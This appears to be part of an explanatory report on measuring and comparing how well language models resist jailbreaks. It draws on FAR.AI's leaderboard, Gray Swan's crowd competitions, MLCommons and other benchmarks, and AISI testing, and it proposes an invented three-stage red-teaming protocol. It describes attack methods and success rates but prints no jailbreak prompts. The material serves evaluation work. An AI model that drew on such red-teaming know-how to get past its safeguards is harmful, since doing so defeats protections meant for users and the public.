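The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends heavily on the method the attacker is assumed to use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity at $24, which appears to be FAR.AI's total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The technical report also gives an estimate of $206 for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and wants to be sure it is reliable. That estimate rises to $954 if the attacker skips the quick check on eight requests and tests every attack in full.

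Grok 4.5 was still the cheapest model to jailbreak with each method, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was next, so the order is more trustworthy than the prices. But the order doesn't hold in every domain. The random attacks included no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The $58 attack on Grok therefore worked in at least one domain, not in every domain as the announcement states.

The $14,000 is a lower limit, and it depends partly on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. FAR.AI calculates the least an attacker would probably have to spend if the true share were that high. By the same formula, 2,000 failures would have raised the limit to about $28,000, even though the models would have been no safer.

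### Does the ranking depend on the attacker?

The announcement says that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten on some models. The success rate rose by a larger factor, because the expert designed only half as many attacks. It went from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5 (about 12 times as high) and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro (about 26 times as high).

Grok was still the weaker model against expert-designed attacks, but by a smaller margin. A random attack was 3.5 times as likely to be a universal jailbreak on Grok as on Gemini, while an expert-designed one was 1.7 times as likely. Timm and colleagues also ranked the ten combinations of these two models and five domains by attack success rate, once for random attacks and once for expert-designed ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical orders. The team concludes that the expert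 exploited the same weaknesses more effectively and did not find new ones.

That is reassuring, but the expert had little chance to find anything new. The expert worked with the same 67 techniques, had to spread the attacks evenly over the 23 main ones, and didn't tailor any attack to a particular model. The attacks also came from only one person. A red-teamer who could watch each model's replies and invent techniques might have produced a different ranking of the models.

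### Universal jailbreaks the toolkit didn't find

Other testers have found universal jailbreaks in models that resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, mentioned one in an August 2026 AI Frontiers article he co-wrote. It got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, and was probably one of the jailbreaks that AISI's experts developed, often within hours, before Sol's launch.

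OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated July 9. FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of July 13, after OpenAI's repairs, so it faced a better-defended system than AISI had. AISI's experts also had inside access and could adapt their attacks. The two groups tested different uses of the model as well. FAR.AI sent chat messages with scripted follow-ups. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, AISI's jailbreaks kept working through long cybersecurity tasks in which the model used tools.

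FAR.AI's attacks also included no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, though AISI had developed one that spring. The Decoder also reports that AISI's jailbreak worked on every request in its test, so a looser definition of "universal" can't explain the difference. OpenAI had again updated its safeguards between the two tests.

These results are compatible. FAR.AI's clean result suggests that someone who combines publicly known techniques will struggle against Sol, and AISI's suggests that a skilled team with inside access will not. If the company is worried about the first kind of attacker, FAR.AI's ranking is good evidence that Sol is a better choice than Grok 4.5. The ranking doesn't show whether Sol or Fable 5 would hold out longer against experts. AISI was among the organizations that found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before its release, which is weak evidence that Fable 5 is harder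 to break, because the testers may have had different amounts of time and access for the two models.

### A crowd attacking anonymous models

Public competitions let attackers adapt freely. Gray Swan has run 19 since September 2024, in which people try to break models without being told which is which. It relaunched its competition platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The rules, dates and prizes are the same for every model, but contestants choose their own prompts.

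In the competition held from November 16 to 27, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or about 2.8% of the time. Of the 24 models Gray Swan ranks, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3%, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%.

All the models faced the same crowd, but they may not have faced the same attacks. Only 1,179 contestants, about a quarter of the crowd, broke anything, and they averaged 133 breaks each, so the rates depend on what those contestants chose to do. If a contestant found a technique that worked on one model and used it repeatedly, that model's rate would rise. An equally bad weakness in another model would not raise its rate if nobody found it. Hiding the models' names prevents contestants from picking targets by reputation, but they can still spend more time on a model that turns out to be easy to break.

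Counting every message as an attempt also skews the results, because a break that takes ten messages adds one success and nine failures. A model that fails in long conversations, like the company's Model A, would look more robust than it is. These effects are unlikely to explain the 38-fold gap between Terra and Nemotron, but they could easily change the ranking of models with similar rates.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan uses attacks from the competitions in the private benchmarks on its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which it launched on December 1, 2026. Gray Swan can therefore repeat some of the crowd's attacks on each new model, but these attacks no longer adapt to the model. The table gives the tracker's failure rates for three models released in November.

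| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The order is the same in both domains. But models that were targets in the competitions may be at a disadvantage, as Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been in Anthropic's test with competition attacks.

### The same attacks for dozens of models

*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes version 0.5 of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, which keeps nearly everything the same across models. It tests each model on the ordinary AILuminate prompts and then with a standard set of attacks, and one judge scores both sets of responses. For 39 text models, the average Resilience Gap, or drop in safety under attack, was 19.81 percentage points, and 35 of them got a lower grade. Five models that also accept images had an average gap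 of 25.27 points.

MLCommons also found that models differ widely in which attack tactics work on them, so a model's overall score depends on the mix of tactics in the test. In a hypothetical example, one tactic works 40% of the time on Model A and 10% on Model B, and another works 5% of the time on Model A and 30% on Model B. If three quarters of the attacks use the first tactic and the rest use the second, attacks succeed 31% of the time on Model A and 15% on Model B. If the proportions are swapped, the rates are 14% and 25%, which reverses the ranking.

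No mix of attacks is right for every purpose, but testers can at least choose one deliberately. In February 2026, MLCommons complained that organizations were using informal collections of attacks, so each was testing something different without saying so. It proposed a classification that assigns each single-message attack to exactly one category, based on how the attack influences the model. Testers could then check that they had covered every category and report a separate score for each. Their tests would still leave out attacks that nobody has thought of yet and attacks that take a long conversation.

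The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, also launched on December 1, covers 56 models. Its score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones on similar subjects, with more weight on refusals. FAR.AI's leaderboard measures only how often a model refuses harmful requests. The index avoids subjects where people disagree about the right response, such as bias, and it uses only common adversarial techniques for now.

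Artificial Analysis tests models with openly available weights on its own computers, without safety filters, and tests other models through their developers' services, with whatever filters those include. This suits the threat model, because an attacker can run an open model without filters. But the score would be too pessimistic for a company that planned to add its own filter to an open model.

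### Developers and governments as common attackers

A developer can also serve as the common attacker. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's models. Each company's results compared both developers' models on the same tests, which system cards seldom do. But a company may have used its test, or something like it, to improve its own models, while its rival's models would face the test for the first time. Because both companies acted as testers, readers can check whether each developer's models do better on its own tests. There was little sign of this in one jailbreak scenario, where OpenAI found Claude models about as robust as its own o3.

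AISI, a government body with no competing model to sell, comes closest to being an expert attacker that every developer faces. Davies says his team has worked with most of the leading developers over two years. It adapts its attacks fully to each model and uses broadly the same definition of a universal jailbreak each time. But the hours it spends, the access it gets and the results it publishes vary. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that AISI had released results for five models without naming them, which made the results useless to anyone choosing between models. AISI has since allowed developers to publish some of its findings under the models' names, but it still doesn't rank the models.

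Kaiyom and colleagues at Stanford took a simpler approach and ran five fixed safety benchmarks on 24 named models. Before that, none of the models they surveyed had up-to-date public results on all five. Running the same tests on every model was an improvement over letting developers choose their own, even though the tests didn't adapt to each model.

### Testers who work for the developers

Many of these testers also do business with the companies they rank. AI Frontiers notes that FAR.AI tests models before release for many leading developers. Gray Swan advertises a similar service in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. Its *Latest News* names Anthropic and OpenAI among its customers and says leading AI developers helped offer the prizes for its new competition. Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its index with NVIDIA and Microsoft, both of which make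 models, and with support from Gray Swan.

There is no evidence that any of them changed a score to please a customer, and they would risk their reputations by doing so. But these ties could distort a ranking even if everyone is honest. A developer that hires a tester learns which of the tester's attacks work and can fix those weaknesses before the public test. This makes its model safer, but the improvement may be greatest against that tester's methods, which would give it an advantage over developers that hired someone else.

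A tester could reduce this problem by keeping some attacks out of its paid work and using them only for the public ranking. It could also disclose which ranked developers were its customers.

### Do the rankings agree?

The results of these tests agree most on which models are at the top and bottom. F5 Labs, part of a security company, scores models on how well they resist common jailbreaks and prompt injections. In August 2026, it gave Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 97.62, with Fable 5 within a point of that, while Grok 4.5 came last with 45.20. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in Fable 5 and the most in Grok 4.5. Cisco's leaderboard tests models without added guardrails, using both single messages and longer conversations. Anthropic's models held seven of its top ten places when the blogger pinishv wrote about it.

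This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because FAR.AI and F5 Labs both rely largely on common attacks. Both tests will miss any weaknesses that only a more inventive attacker would find.

Among the most robust models, the tests either show no difference or rank different developers first. Fable 5 and Sol tied at zero in FAR.AI's test. On Anthropic's set of competition attacks, its own Opus 5 was far more robust than Sol, but an OpenAI model was the hardest to break in Gray Swan's November competition. These tests covered different models and kinds of attack, so all the results could be correct, but the company couldn't use them to choose between the two developers' best models.

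Scores from different months can be especially misleading. F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 in July, the lowest of the latest flagship models, and 70.28 in August. The test, the settings or the model's safeguards may have changed, but we can't tell which from the scores alone. Comparing Grok 4.3's July score with Grok 4.5's August score would make the newer model look much safer, but Grok 4.5 scored lower than Grok 4.3 in August. FAR.AI's results mostly support the August scores, since Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks than Grok 4.3 under random attack, though it no longer had any for biology.

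### A protocol for two models

The company could combine these approaches to compare Models A and B. It would begin by writing down its threat model, what counts as success and how it will use the results. It would test both chatbots in the same week, as finished products with their filters on, and record the versions. People who score the responses wouldn't know which model wrote them. (All the results below are invented.)

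In stage 1, each model gets the same fixed set of 200 harmful prompts, along with some harmless ones to check whether it refuses too much. Model A gives 6 harmful answers and Model B gives 14, as in the company's first benchmark.

Because the prompts are the same, the company can focus on those where the models differ. Suppose 4 prompts produced harmful answers from both models, 2 only from Model A and 10 only from Model B. If the models were equally safe, the harmful answer to each of the 12 prompts where they differed would be equally likely to come from either model. A split of 10 to 2 or worse, in either direction, would then happen about 4% of the time. Comparing the two totals without matching the prompts raises that figure to about 7%, so matching makes the evidence somewhat stronger without requiring more prompts.

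**Stage 2: adaptive attacks with equal time.** Twelve testers each spend five hours on Model A and five on Model B, with the models shown under neutral names. The company prepares two sets of ten goals of similar difficulty. Each tester uses one set on each model, so nobody attempts the same goal twice, and the company decides at random which set goes with which model. Testers may send whatever they like, but they can't carry unused time over to the other model.

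A tester who attacks two models will probably do better on the second because of practice. Suppose a tester with no practice would achieve 4 goals against Model A and 3 against Model B, and that practice adds 2 goals to the score for whichever model comes second.

| Order | Goals achieved against Model A | Goals achieved against Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A first | 4 | 5 |
| Model B first | 6 | 3 |
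| Average of the two orders | 5 | 4 |

If everyone attacked Model A first, Model B would look weaker even though it is stronger. The company should choose six testers at random to start with Model A and have the other six start with Model B. The practice effect then cancels out, and the average difference is one goal, which is correct. It won't cancel out if attacking Model A teaches testers more about Model B than attacking Model B teaches them about Model A. To check for this, the company can compare the first sessions alone, though that leaves only six testers for each model.

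The company should compare the models tester by tester. It shouldn't treat the 120 goals attempted against each model as 120 independent trials, because a skilled tester will achieve more of their goals than a poor one. If 10 of the 12 testers achieve more goals against Model A and 2 achieve more against Model B, the calculation is the same as in the first stage, and a result that lopsided would again happen by chance about 4% of the time.

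Equal hours don't guarantee equal numbers of messages, since one chatbot may respond more slowly. Hours are the better limit if the company is worried about people typing by hand, and messages or money if it is worried about automated attacks. Either way, it should log every message so that it can also report how many goals the testers had achieved after 10, 50 and 200 messages. An attacking program can follow the same plan, provided it starts each run with no memory of the last.

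In these invented results, Model A is safer on the fixed prompts and Model B is safer under attack. Averaging each model's two results would hide this difference, and which result matters more depends on the company's threat model.

**Stage 3 is an open-ended search with no score.** The company stops treating the models equally and looks for the worst problems it can find. It might hire a doctor to investigate Model A's lapses in long conversations and a native speaker to investigate Model B's lapses in a foreign language. These experts can change their goals, ask for more time and bring in other specialists.

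The searchers' report describes each failure, how reliably they could reproduce it and how many hours they had spent. They could also grade the severity of jailbreaks on a scale like the Frontier Model Forum's, which Ferreira describes. The report gives no success rate or total number of failures for either model, because those would mostly reflect where the searchers chose to look.

If the doctor discovers at this stage that Model A recommends a fatal drug combination, the company should try the same conversation on Model B and then give the doctor the same number of hours to adapt it to Model B. If Model B still doesn't recommend a fatal combination and Model A's developer can't fix the problem, the company has a good reason to reject Model A, whatever the results of the first two stages.
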